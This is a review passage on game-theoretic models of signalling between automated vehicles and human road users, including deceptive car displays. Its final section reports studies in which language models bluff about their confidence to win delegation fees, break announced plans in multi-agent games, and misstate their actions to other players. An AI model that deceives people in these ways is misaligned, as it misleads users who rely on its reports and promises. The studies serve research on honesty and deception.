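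*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) tested repeated signal failures. In the study, 36 people watched videos of a car approaching across a car park at 15 km/h, with a light signal added to its windscreen. Trust rose after a series of encounters in which the light matched the car's movement. Trust and acceptance fell significantly after a further series with several mismatches. The 17 participants aged 65 or over rated the display more favourably than the younger ones at every stage. Nobody had to cross in front of the car, so the study measured people's opinions rather than the risks they took.

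Trust can also build over weeks. Hensch and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust rose steadily as they used a display in three sessions over three weeks. None of these experiments followed people for months with a display that was occasionally deliberately false, as it would be under a policy of benevolent deception.

More recent research also examines messages that mislead without being false. For example, a car may truthfully show that it is yielding, but to a different pedestrian further along the road. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 virtual-reality experiment on multi-lane streets and conclude that a display can mislead people when several vehicles are present. A driver or pedestrian who has been misled this way may trust the display less, even though its message was true.

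### When drivers learn the policy

The unwarned drivers in the simulator had little chance to find out that the display could be false. Regular road users would have many more chances. If false signals were as frequent as in the filmed encounters, a driver would meet the first one after about 12 turns on average, and about 92% of drivers would meet at least one within 30 turns.

Drivers would also find these lies easier to spot than a flexible car's bluff, because the car visibly does something different from what it displayed. Even a driver who benefited from the mismatch has reason to believe the next message less.

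The policy's more common lie is to show "yielding" when the car will go first, so that a driver who would wait anyway brakes harder. If drivers learn the full policy and can recognise these encounters from the speeds and distances, they will know that the message is false and will brake as they would have without it.

If drivers cannot tell which "yielding" displays are false, they have to doubt all of them. With the payoffs of the original left-turn game, 28 lies for every 100 honest displays raise the chance that a car showing "yielding" will go anyway to just above 3/14, which is enough to make the driver wait for every such car. The 100 honest cars then stop for drivers who do not move. If each side loses 100 in a crash, three lies for every 100 honest displays are enough to cause the same problem.

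In the other lie, the car shows "going" while it yields, to hurry a driver who would turn first anyway. A driver who knows that cars showing "going" often slow down has less reason to hurry, so the gain in PET shrinks.

In the persuasion model, some misleading messages can work even on drivers who know the fleet's best rule for sending them, since those drivers are still willing to wait. Benevolent deception at the left turn, by contrast, improves safety only while the driver holds a particular false belief, and publicizing the deception removes that belief. Results from unwarned drivers can therefore show that a lie works at first, but not that it will keep working.

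The warned group is closer to this situation but does not reproduce it. Those drivers knew that the display might be false, but not how often or in which encounters, and they had only a few drives to find out. If a manufacturer published a low rate of false displays, trust might fall less than it did after the vague warning. But the rate would have to be very low. With the heavier crash penalty, a driver who knew that even 3 in 103 "yielding" displays were false would do better to wait.

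## Do other models fitted to road data reach the same conclusions?

Liu and colleagues fitted their game to film of one junction in Shanghai and assumed that drivers believe every display. Other researchers have fitted games to motorway traffic and to pedestrians walking in front of a small automated car, making different assumptions about how people reason. None of those vehicles had a display, so they could signal only through movement, such as slowing down or edging towards the next lane. The results can't confirm or refute the advice to disclose early and truthfully, but they show which parts of it would change with other data or another theory of the driver.

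### Aggressive and conservative drivers

*A Discretionary Lane-Changing Decision-Making Mechanism Incorporating Drivers' Heterogeneity* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) models lane changes made by choice as a signalling game, in traffic that mixes automated and ordinary vehicles. Drivers can be aggressive or conservative, and each kind has its own payoffs. This is closer to the standard signalling game than the left-turn model, because the sender's type is a disposition rather than a plan made for the occasion.

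The data came from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), an American government programme that recorded the positions of vehicles on motorways. Shao and colleagues estimated the payoffs in two layers. In a procedure of this kind, the first layer is a genetic algorithm that generates many candidate sets of payoffs, discards those that fit badly, and recombines and alters the rest. The second layer uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium to predict behaviour under each candidate, so that it can be compared with the data. This layer is necessary because what drivers do depends on what each expects of the other as well as on the payoffs.

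Shao and colleagues then compared the game in simulation with a traditional rule based on the space available for changing lanes. At different traffic densities, vehicles using the game completed more of their lane changes. The reciprocal of their time to collision was also more stable. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed, so its reciprocal rises from 0.1 at ten seconds to 0.5 at two seconds. A stable value means fewer sudden changes in danger, but not necessarily less danger on average. The results changed little with the proportions of aggressive and conservative drivers.

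This comparison doesn't isolate the value of signalling. A rule based on space leaves out the other driver's type and likely response, so a game could improve on it by including either. A more informative comparison would have used a model with the same types and payoffs but no signals.

### When people choose the better action most of the time

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a driver who thinks turning is slightly better than waiting always turns. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, relaxes this. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and they expect the same of each other. In the common logit version, the probability of choosing an action with expected payoff *u* is proportional to

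*e*^(λ*u*)

where λ measures how reliably people pick the better action. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach the strict best reply.

The left-turn model also uses a logit formula, but its randomness represents factors that the camera did not record and the drivers are assumed to know. In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, each driver knows that the other may make mistakes and takes this into account.

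In the left-turn game with invented payoffs, turning is worth 3 − 13*q* to the driver and waiting is worth *q*, where *q* is the chance that the car will go. The driver therefore turns with probability

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−λ(3 − 14*q*)))

| Chance that the car will go | Strict best reply | λ = 3 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Turn | Over 99% turn | 95% | 71% |
| **17%** | Turn | 88% | 66% | 55% |
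| **21% (3/14)** | Either | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **33%** | Wait | 1% | 16% | 38% |
| **50%** | Wait | Under 1% | 2% | 23% |

The 17% row corresponds to the faulty display that showed "yielding" on one in five of the cars that would go, and the 33% row to the one that showed it on half of them. With strict best replies, the worse fault reverses every driver's choice. With λ = 1, the share who turn falls from 66% to 16%.

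A gradual response matters even more for the fleet of 1,000 cars, because its best display rule left drivers indifferent between turning and waiting. If λ is 1, half of them turn at that point. The rule under which 275 flexible cars bluff would then cause 25 collisions and give the fleet an average payoff of 1.21 instead of 1.65, which is less than the 1.33 from an honest rule. The fleet does best with about 90 bluffing cars, which gives it an average payoff of 1.43 and causes about three collisions. Drivers' errors, like partial distrust, therefore make it better for the fleet to bluff less.

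If λ is below about 0.3, the simultaneous left-turn game also loses its two orderly equilibria, in which one side nearly always goes and the other nearly always waits, because each side is too erratic for the other to rely on. At λ = 0.3, each side goes 36% of the time and they collide in about 13% of encounters. A message that only told the two sides which equilibrium to expect would have no effect, since only one equilibrium remains.

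### Merging onto a motorway

Arbis and Dixit, in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, fitted a quantal response equilibrium to drivers joining Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They used 45 minutes of NGSIM data from April 2005 and studied moments when a vehicle on the on-ramp had just passed one in the adjacent lane. The on-ramp driver could merge in front or not, and the main-lane driver could give way or not. Decelerating at 0.25 metres per second squared or more counted as giving way. They excluded encounters in which either vehicle was moving at less than 10 km/h, leaving 397 encounters.

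Each driver's expected payoff depends on what the other will probably do, so the probability of merging and the probability of giving way depend on each other. Arbis and Dixit started with a 40% chance of merging and a 50% chance of giving way, and estimated the payoffs from these. They then used the payoffs to recalculate both probabilities, and repeated the cycle ten times so that the values would settle.

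The estimates suggest that on-ramp drivers preferred to merge near the end of their lane, perhaps to get further up the queue, while main-lane drivers were more willing to give way earlier. Near the end of the ramp, on-ramp drivers were therefore more likely to merge than main-lane drivers were to let them in. A message about either side's plan could resolve the most disagreement there. Arbis and Dixit suggest using the model to study radio communication between vehicles, which could reduce drivers' misjudgments of each other.

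They tested the model by splitting the encounters at random ten times, fitting it to 70% and predicting the other 30%.

| Average per test set of 119 encounters | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| **On-ramp drivers who merged** | 45.30 | 44.67 |
| **Main-lane drivers who gave way** | 23.00 | 25.44 |

These totals are close, but they are easy to match without a game. Applying the whole sample's merging rate of 39% to every test set would have predicted 46.4 merges. Arbis and Dixit also say that the model reproduces the variation in choices. The standard deviations they give for the predictions come from a formula that uses only the number of encounters and the average probability, and the observed ones match the same formula, so the standard deviations must agree if the averages do.

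The figures for giving way are also inconsistent. According to the paper's description of the sample, main-lane drivers gave way in 53.9% of encounters. At that rate, each test set would include about 64 cases of giving way, not 23. The payoffs are also costs in the printed choice formulas but benefits in the discussion. With every variable at its average, the published estimates imply a 15% chance of giving way if the payoffs are benefits, which is close to the 19% in the test sets, and an 85% chance if they are costs.

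Arbis and Dixit did not fit a Nash equilibrium to the same encounters, so their results can't show that allowing for error improved the predictions. Lian and colleagues describe a later comparison on NGSIM lane changes, in which a quantal response model by Wang and co-authors predicted 91.5% of decisions and did better than an earlier game.

Lian and colleagues' model applies the idea to left turns. The turning vehicle chooses among three accelerations and the oncoming one among five. Payoffs combine safety, travel time and traffic rules, and drivers may weigh these differently for each of the 15 combinations of accelerations. A neural network learns the weights and the size of drivers' errors together. In simulations, they found the model more realistic and efficient than Nash models. It is the closest alternative to the left-turn model of Liu and colleagues, but neither vehicle sends a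 message in it, so it can't be used to check that model's conclusions about disclosure.

### Pedestrians who played chicken with a car

In a model called Sequential Chicken, people act unpredictably because it is the best strategy, not because they make mistakes, as they do in a quantal response equilibrium. A pedestrian and a car approach a crossing point on a grid, and on each turn both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, and meeting at the crossing point gives each of them a penalty, *U*crash, also measured in seconds. *U*crash is thus the delay that someone would accept to avoid a collision. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes the parameter in an earlier version of the model as a ratio between the value of avoiding a collision and the value of saving time.

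The solution works backwards from the crossing point, because the value of each position depends on the positions that could follow it. Both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will. Once one slows and the other does not, the contest ends and the faster one goes first. The model's designers wanted a car that could make progress among pedestrians. If a car always stops, people learn to walk out in front of it, and it may never get through.

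Soni and Fox (2026) describe their experiment in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* as the first test with a real automated vehicle. They asked 27 volunteers to cross the car's path 20 times each. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a passenger who could stop it at once. The volunteers had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to match. Every half second, the car checked whether the two paths conflicted and, if they did, chose "fast" or "slow" at random with probabilities set by the model.

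The volunteers were truthfully told in writing that the car would change its speed, either to let them pass or to try to pass first. To keep the contests even, the experimenter started the car nearer after a pedestrian had won and further away after a loss. The pedestrians' success rate of 57% therefore doesn't show how often people would win in ordinary traffic.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a conflict, and pedestrians immediately slowed down in 150 of those (26%). Soni and Fox tried different values of *U*crash and got the best fit at 3 seconds. With that value, the model closely matched the rise in yielding between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point. Closer than that, it predicted that about half of pedestrians would yield, but nearly all did. The model doesn't let pedestrians stop completely, as real ones can. Few pedestrians got within 1 metre without having already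 yielded.

People would not accept a collision with ordinary traffic to save three seconds, but Soni and Fox point out that this car was too slow to do much harm and that its passenger could intervene. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they were deliberately testing the passenger. The model also counts coming uncomfortably close as a collision, so the three seconds may partly measure the discomfort of a near miss. Earlier laboratory and virtual-reality studies also produced surprisingly low values.

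The fit also assumes that both players share one value of *U*crash and respond optimally to each other. But the car was playing as if a collision were as bad as losing 100 seconds, so it didn't behave as a pedestrian in the fitted equilibrium would expect. The 3-second estimate makes the model's curve resemble what people did, but it doesn't directly measure how they weighed the risk.

The experiment also provides little evidence about honesty. The car sampled a new action every half second without regard to its earlier actions, so it had no plan beyond its current action that it could disclose or misrepresent through its movements.

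### Movements chosen to inform

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, propose a model in which drivers choose movements partly for the information they convey. A driver who needs to change lanes edges over to show how much the change matters, then has to estimate what the other driver now believes about this need (a second-order belief). The same movement can also test whether the other driver will defend the gap. Li and colleagues criticise the game by Shao and co-authors for treating the signal and the sender's type as separate without measuring how much the signal conveys about the type.

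The model measures the information a movement conveys as the distance between the other driver's belief before and after it. If the belief that a driver needs to change lanes rises from 50% to 90%, the movement has conveyed about 0.53 bits, compared with about 0.03 bits if the belief rises only to 60%. "Pride" is the information a driver conveys, and "inquiry" is the information the driver can expect to gain from the response. The model adds both to ordinary payoffs such as speed, comfort and safety.

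Li and colleagues present this as Bayesian persuasion, but drivers in traffic are not bound to a published rule for signalling. They solve the model by limiting how far each driver reasons. The first driver anticipates how the second will interpret a movement, but the second interprets it as if the first were not trying to influence anyone. The second driver would therefore believe a first driver who exaggerated the need to change lanes, just as the display is believed in the left-turn model.

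Li and colleagues used 42 lane changes from NGSIM. Most of their statistics cover 24 mandatory changes, which drivers had to make, and 16 optional ones. They estimated how much weight each driver gave to each payoff, then predicted where vehicles would be three seconds later. In test scenes, adding communication to the model reduced the average prediction error from 1.72 to 1.46 metres (14.7%) for mandatory changes and from 1.15 to 1.07 metres (6.8%) for optional ones. The summary's figure of "up to 20%" comes from the scenes used to fit the model.

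Even the smaller figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers divided each lane change, typically about 15 seconds long, into 50 three-second scenes, so neighbouring scenes must overlap heavily. Some test scenes may therefore share most of their content with scenes used to fit the model.

The estimated weights are evidence against the idea that drivers try to make their intentions clear. The average weight on conveying information was negative, at −0.141 for mandatory lane changes and −0.184 for optional ones, and it was positive for only two drivers making optional changes. Removing this term from the model of optional changes slightly reduced the test error, from 1.068 to 1.057 metres. If drivers rarely signal their plans through movement, a display that shows a plan explicitly would give them information they seldom get from each other, and payoffs estimated from today's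 traffic may not predict well how they would use it.

Li and colleagues also had ten people drive against each other in pairs in linked simulators, then rate how clearly they had communicated and how well they had understood the other driver. For movements that conveyed little information by the model's measure, ratings of clarity rose with that measure (*p* = 0.07). Ratings of understanding rose with the information received (*p* = 0.08), though this explained only 12% of the variation. Neither result reaches the usual 5% level, although Li and colleagues call the correlations significant in their conclusion. A further analysis of the less informative movements did reach that level (*p* = 0.016).

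### How much a crash costs

The standard a display must meet depends heavily on whether a crash is treated as being as bad as losing 3 seconds or 100. If turning now would save a driver two seconds, the driver should turn at any crash risk below 40% with the 3-second figure, but only below about 2% with the 100-second figure.

Some modellers choose values by hand. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for every payoff in a game between a cyclist and a car at a pedestrian crossing. In their first version, an automated car always stops, so the cyclist rides across. When they add a fine of 15 for crossing and adjust the other payoffs to give the car priority, the only equilibrium is that the cyclist yields and the car goes. They also simulate a million encounters and find fewer collisions as the share of automated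 cars rises, which follows from payoffs that make stopping the automated car's best choice.

The other models take more from data, but none gives a convincing price for a crash. The units differ from row to row.

| Model | Source of the parameters | Cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Liu and colleagues** | 484 left-turn encounters | No separate term |
| **Arbis and Dixit** | 397 merging encounters | About 0 for the merging driver and 2 for the main-lane driver, at average speeds |
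| **Soni and Fox** | 572 moments of conflict | 3 seconds for pedestrians; 100 seconds set for the car |
| **Li and colleagues** | 42 lane changes | 10, set by hand |
| **Michieli and Badia** | Set by hand | 200 to 600 |

Traffic data mostly show people avoiding each other, which gives little basis for estimating how bad they think a crash would be. Experiments have the same limitation because they have to prevent injuries. Fitted payoffs are better evidence about smaller trade-offs, such as whether drivers prefer to merge early or late.

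### Which theory of the driver?

Researchers have fitted models based on perfect Bayesian equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and limited reasoning to NGSIM data, and have reported good results each time. But Shao and colleagues compared their game with a rule based on space, Arbis and Dixit compared theirs with observed totals, and Li and colleagues compared theirs with a version that left out communication. Nobody compared the three theories on the same encounters, so these results don't show which describes drivers best.

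The choice of model affects how drivers are predicted to respond to deception. In both a perfect Bayesian equilibrium and a quantal response equilibrium, drivers discount a signal according to how often senders misuse it. Their response changes abruptly in the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, once the signal becomes too unreliable, but gradually in the quantal response equilibrium. The second driver in the model by Li and colleagues treats every movement as an honest sign of intent. An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by varying how often a signal is false and giving people time to learn the rate.

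None of the fitted models is based on such an experiment. Some drivers in the NGSIM data may have feinted, but the data contain vehicle positions and don't record what drivers intended. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, selfish vehicles sent false information to a roadside controller. This usually reduced the junction's capacity, but occasionally improved traffic flow when some lanes were busier than others. Because the controller was software, the result doesn't show how people would respond.

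Of the studies here, only the left-turn study, which tested 24 drivers in a simulator, both fitted a game and showed people false messages, but its payoffs came from film of vehicles without displays. Ye and colleagues conclude from the experiment that designers should treat the disclosure policy, drivers' trust and traffic efficiency as linked. Estimating that link would require a model in which each false message can change how the same driver responds to the next one.

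## Do language models disclose as the theory predicts?

None of the vehicles in the road data could send a message in words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, communicate almost entirely in words, and researchers can question them thousands of times under different incentives. But the tests closest to signalling theory mostly ask a model to report a fact or its confidence that it will succeed, not what it plans to do.

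Some of these findings also apply to intentions. "I will probably succeed" is a claim about an ability, like an automated car's claim that it cannot stop. In both cases the sender may gain by exaggerating, and the receiver has to allow for that. But only a plan can be abandoned after it is announced, so a language model that reports facts fully could still fail to do what it said it would. A few studies test announced actions, though in abstract games with no human players.

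### Why a biased sender speaks in intervals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 cheap-talk model shows how much a sender can convey when its goals differ slightly from the receiver's. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of this model. The state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − ω)² and the sender's is −(*a* − ω − *b*)², so the receiver wants an action equal to the state and the sender wants one that is higher by *b*.

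Suppose automated vans need between 30 and 130 metres to stop. An oncoming driver wants to leave exactly the room a van needs, but each van aims for 10 metres more. If 30 metres counts as 0 and 130 metres as 1, then *b* is 0.1. The vans have no certificates to prove their stopping distances, so they can only claim them.

Exact, honest claims cannot be an equilibrium. If drivers believed every figure, a van that needs 70 metres would claim 80, and if drivers then learned to subtract 10 metres, it would claim 90.

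A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the sender says only whether the state is below or above a cut *t*. The receiver then picks the middle of the interval, which is *t*/2 for "below" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "above". A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two, so its preferred action, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = ¼ + *t*/2

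which gives

*t* = ½ − 2*b*

The cut must be above 0, so this equilibrium exists only if *b* is below ¼. With a larger bias, the sender can convey nothing.

When *b* is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. For the vans, the messages are "under 60 metres" and "over 60 metres", and drivers respond by leaving 45 or 95 metres. A van that needs 59 metres would prefer 69, which is 24 metres from 45 and 26 from 95, so it truthfully sends "under 60 metres". The upper interval is longer because every van prefers more space than it needs, so "over 60 metres" has to cover a wide enough range that drivers respond by leaving too much space for a van that needs only 59.

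With more than two intervals, each is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there were three intervals at *b* = 0.1, the second would be longer than 0.4 and the third longer than 0.8. Together they would take up more than 1.2, which does not fit between 0 and 1, so two is the maximum.

The vagueness hurts both sides. At *b* = 0.1, the receiver's average squared error is 0.031. It would be 0.083 with no message and zero with full information. The sender's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the receiver knew the state exactly. Both would gain if the sender could commit to honest reports.

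### Language models that reveal almost everything

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. The tests covered five levels of bias and five prompts, and produced 39,569 messages.

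The receiver was a statistical program that learned from a language model's other messages how the model's words related to the state. The researchers scored the messages from 0, if they revealed nothing about the state, to 1, if they showed which of 20 equal ranges it was in. The table gives the average scores under the three basic prompts.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Most information possible in equilibrium | Information in the language models' messages |
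|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **0.01** | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| **0.04** | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| **0.08** | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| **0.12** | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages. The other models became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the sender's own payoff.

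The language models typically stated the true number plus their bias instead of naming an interval. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.50, a model would send "0.62". This message is false, but a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state. It is also the best message to send to a receiver who takes every number at face value, like the driver in the fitted left-turn model. One can't tell from the messages whether the language models allowed for such a receiver or simply added two numbers from the prompt.

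The reasoning models could produce the equilibrium messages when told how many intervals the equilibrium has. They named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other four language models never exceeded 0.5%. To check whether the models were computing the intervals or just complying with the prompt, the researchers also gave them a number that was two too large. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named intervals from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. No other language model did so in more than 2%.

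The senders had no reason to be vague in this design. The statistical receiver learns to correct for any consistent exaggeration, so a sender that reveals everything loses only *b*². A sender that names intervals loses more, and the hint raised the language models' losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that the results don't show what language models would do when being vague would reduce their losses.

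*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) describes language models playing The Chameleon, a party game in which players benefit from withholding information. Players have to show that they know a secret word without giving it away to the one player who doesn't. The models gave away too much, even though nobody was trying to extract the word from them.

### Bluffing about confidence

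Language models do not always over-disclose. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied a sender with a clear reason to mislead. A user has two tasks, one after the other. She can do each task herself, which always works, or pay an AI agent to try it. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, her own effort costs 6 and the agent's fee is 2. Doing the task herself leaves her with 4, and delegating leaves her with 10*p* − 2 on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success. She should delegate only if *p* is above 60%.

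The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic agent wants fees, which it earns even when it fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates the task.

Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user expected the truth, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so bluffing would not harm the agent's reputation. In the last round, a strategic agent that the user still trusts no longer needs to protect its reputation, so it reports high confidence on every task, much as flexible cars display "I am going" when bluffing works.

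The prediction for the first round depends on the agent's reputation. If the user would still trust the agent after one failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, the agent bluffs on every hard task only when it values the current fee enough relative to the next one, and otherwise bluffs on some of them.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so a wrong report could not be due to ignorance. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee to create 100 situations. The user was a rule that applied Bayes' theorem exactly, and no people took part.

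| | Equilibrium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluffs on hard tasks, trusting user and high weight on the current fee** | 100% | 72% |
| **Change at the critical weight, where one failure would end trust** | Rises to 100% | Up 12 percentage points |
| **Change at the critical weight, where trust would survive a failure** | None (always 100%) | Up 16 percentage points |
| **Bluffs on hard tasks, all 100 situations** | No single prediction | 56% |

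As the theory predicts, the language model bluffed nearly everywhere and almost always in the expected direction, reporting high confidence on 98% of easy tasks. When its reputation was fragile, it also bluffed more once the current fee carried enough weight. But it was just as cautious when its reputation was safe, and it bluffed less than the equilibrium allows.

Arghal and colleagues attribute the shortfall in bluffing to the language model's pessimism about the user. They asked the model what payoff it expected from each report. Its answers implied a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, although she was certain to do so. When its reputation was safe, the model was also certain to receive the next fee, but it expected less than half of that amount. Random error, as assumed in quantal response equilibrium, explains little, because the model chose the report with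 the higher stated payoff 95% of the time. However, the stated payoffs are generated text and may be rationalisations of the choice instead of its cause. If the explanation is right, the shortfall is not evidence of honesty, and a language model that judged users more accurately would bluff more.

The bluffing persisted when the language model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions, 73% of which it answered correctly. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points too high when it was asked directly and 19 points too high in the game. Its reports also distinguished less well between right and wrong answers in the game, where the gap in average confidence between the two fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

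According to Arghal and colleagues, a user who took reports at face value in the 100 situations would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent, because of the bluffing. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed would still lose about 48%, because the agent gives the same high report for easy and hard tasks and she can't tell which is which. By contrast, a receiver in the cheap-talk benchmark could subtract a known exaggeration from a number. A car display limited to "going" and "yielding" resembles the confidence report, so even drivers who knew how often cars bluffed could recover only part of what the bluffs concealed.

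### People also say more than the theory allows

People playing cheap-talk games in laboratories have long revealed more than equilibrium predicts. This may be because they dislike lying, or because they reason only a step or two ahead about what the other side will do. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, designed an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong to separate these explanations.

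In the first task, the sender saw a colour, blue or green, and sent the message "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chose one of three actions. Both sides wanted action X if the colour was blue. If it was green, the receiver wanted Y, but the sender preferred Z, which was the safe choice for a receiver who did not know the colour. In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing, chooses Z and gets 50 points, but actual receivers averaged 57.56.

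Most of the students played in teams of two, and teammates exchanged written advice before choosing. These notes showed what they expected the other side to do. 85% of the senders' messages were the ones that would earn them the most if those expectations were right. Payoffs came up in 95% of the senders' notes, and only 6% expressed a wish to tell the truth for its own sake.

Senders who saw blue said so 93% of the time. Of those who saw green, 53% said "either", many of them expecting receivers to take the message literally and choose Z. Since 92% of "either" messages came from senders who had seen green, receivers should have chosen Y, but Z was their most common choice. The messages revealed what senders had seen because senders expected receivers to be naive, as many were.

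The students also reported the lower of two dice rolls to the experimenter, with higher reports earning more. Of those who reported honestly, 89% avoided an outright lie about the colour, compared with 75% of the others. The honest reporters were not significantly more likely to name the colour exactly. Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited strategic thinking explains more of the over-communication than a preference for honesty does. The pessimistic language model in *The Confidence Game* is a loose parallel, because it too seems to have responded sensibly to a mistaken picture of the receiver.

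A second task dealt with intentions. The sender announced "heads" or "tails", and then both players chose a side at the same time. The sender won if the choices matched, and the receiver won if they differed. People did not over-communicate in this task, and receivers averaged 30.63 points against an equilibrium value of 30. Although 59% of the announcements were true, they did not help the receiver predict the choice, because senders chose heads about as often after announcing tails (73%) as after announcing heads (75%). Announced plans may have conveyed less than reported facts only because the players' interests were completely opposed in this task and partly shared in the first. At a left turn, where both sides want to avoid a crash, the result could differ.

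### Receivers who notice different things

The receivers discussed so far differ in how much they trust a message or how far they reason about it. In *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026), they also differ in what they notice. The sender chooses how a message should read, a language model writes it with some randomness, and the receiver judges it by the features they are aware of. A receiver's type is defined by which features those are, so two people can read the same email and reach different conclusions even though both reason correctly from what they noticed.

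An invented example applies the idea to a car's display. Suppose that of 100 cars showing "yielding", 90 will yield and 10 will go. Of the cars that will yield, 81 are already slowing, as is one of the cars that will go. A driver who looks only at the display puts the chance that a car will go at 10%, which is below the threshold of 3/14 (about 21%) in the original left-turn game, so the driver turns. A driver who also watches the car's speed waits for the 18 cars that are not slowing, because half of them will go. Neither driver is gullible, but the first turns in front of all 10 cars that will go and the second in front of only one.

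Zhu proposes training receivers to notice more, penalising deceptive instructions to the language model, and changing the mix of receivers a sender faces. In numerical experiments, greater awareness and penalties for deception both reduced successful phishing. The experiments did not measure what real readers notice.

### Is a language model's honesty stable?

Studies of announced actions suggest that a language model has no single level of honesty that a modeller could measure once and use in every game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted, without being bound by its announcement.

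How often a model broke its announcements varied by game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but broke 61.9% in another, and Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% when diners split a restaurant bill equally and each could order a cheap or an expensive meal, but only 15.3% when a group's reward depended on the member who worked least. That difference fits the test of self-commitment. Once the others have matched the effort a speaker announced, working less lowers everyone's reward, including the speaker's. In the restaurant game, a diner who has persuaded the others to order the cheap meal gains by ordering the expensive one.

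Llama's behavior in the restaurant game fits the theory less well. Its agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. GPT-5.2's agents broke their announcements at nearly the same rate, but they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, which left everyone worse off than in Llama's games.

The rate of broken announcements also changed with experience. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, but only 6% in the second, after they had seen the results. In a game where one player has to accept a lower payoff for the group's benefit, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan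 may not reflect the process that produced the action.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in one-shot versions of the same games. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of cases. The researchers assigned the announcements, so this figure measures the models' willingness to abandon a statement they were given, not to make a false one. Most of the models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

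In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 mostly older language models choose one of two actions and then tell another player which they had chosen, either before or after that player moved. Eleven of the models misstated their action significantly more often when the other player had yet to move. At least in a game of pure conflict, then, these models were less reliable when they disclosed pre-emptively, which is what Liu and colleagues recommend for the left turn.

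Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt reduced misstatements in 8 of the 18. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misstated its actions fairly often. In the cheap-talk benchmark, asking for honesty had almost no effect, so a prompt's effect seems to depend on the task and the language model.

Training also appears to affect how often models misstate their actions. Taylor and Bergen compared two pairs of related language models, and in each pair the version trained for reasoning did so more often in the competitive game. They call this evidence correlational because reasoning models also receive more training in general and the developers don't publish the details.

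Even a rate measured in the right game may not hold with a different partner. When Shi and colleagues mixed language models from different companies in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. This led to payoff differences in the first round that were still present in the tenth.
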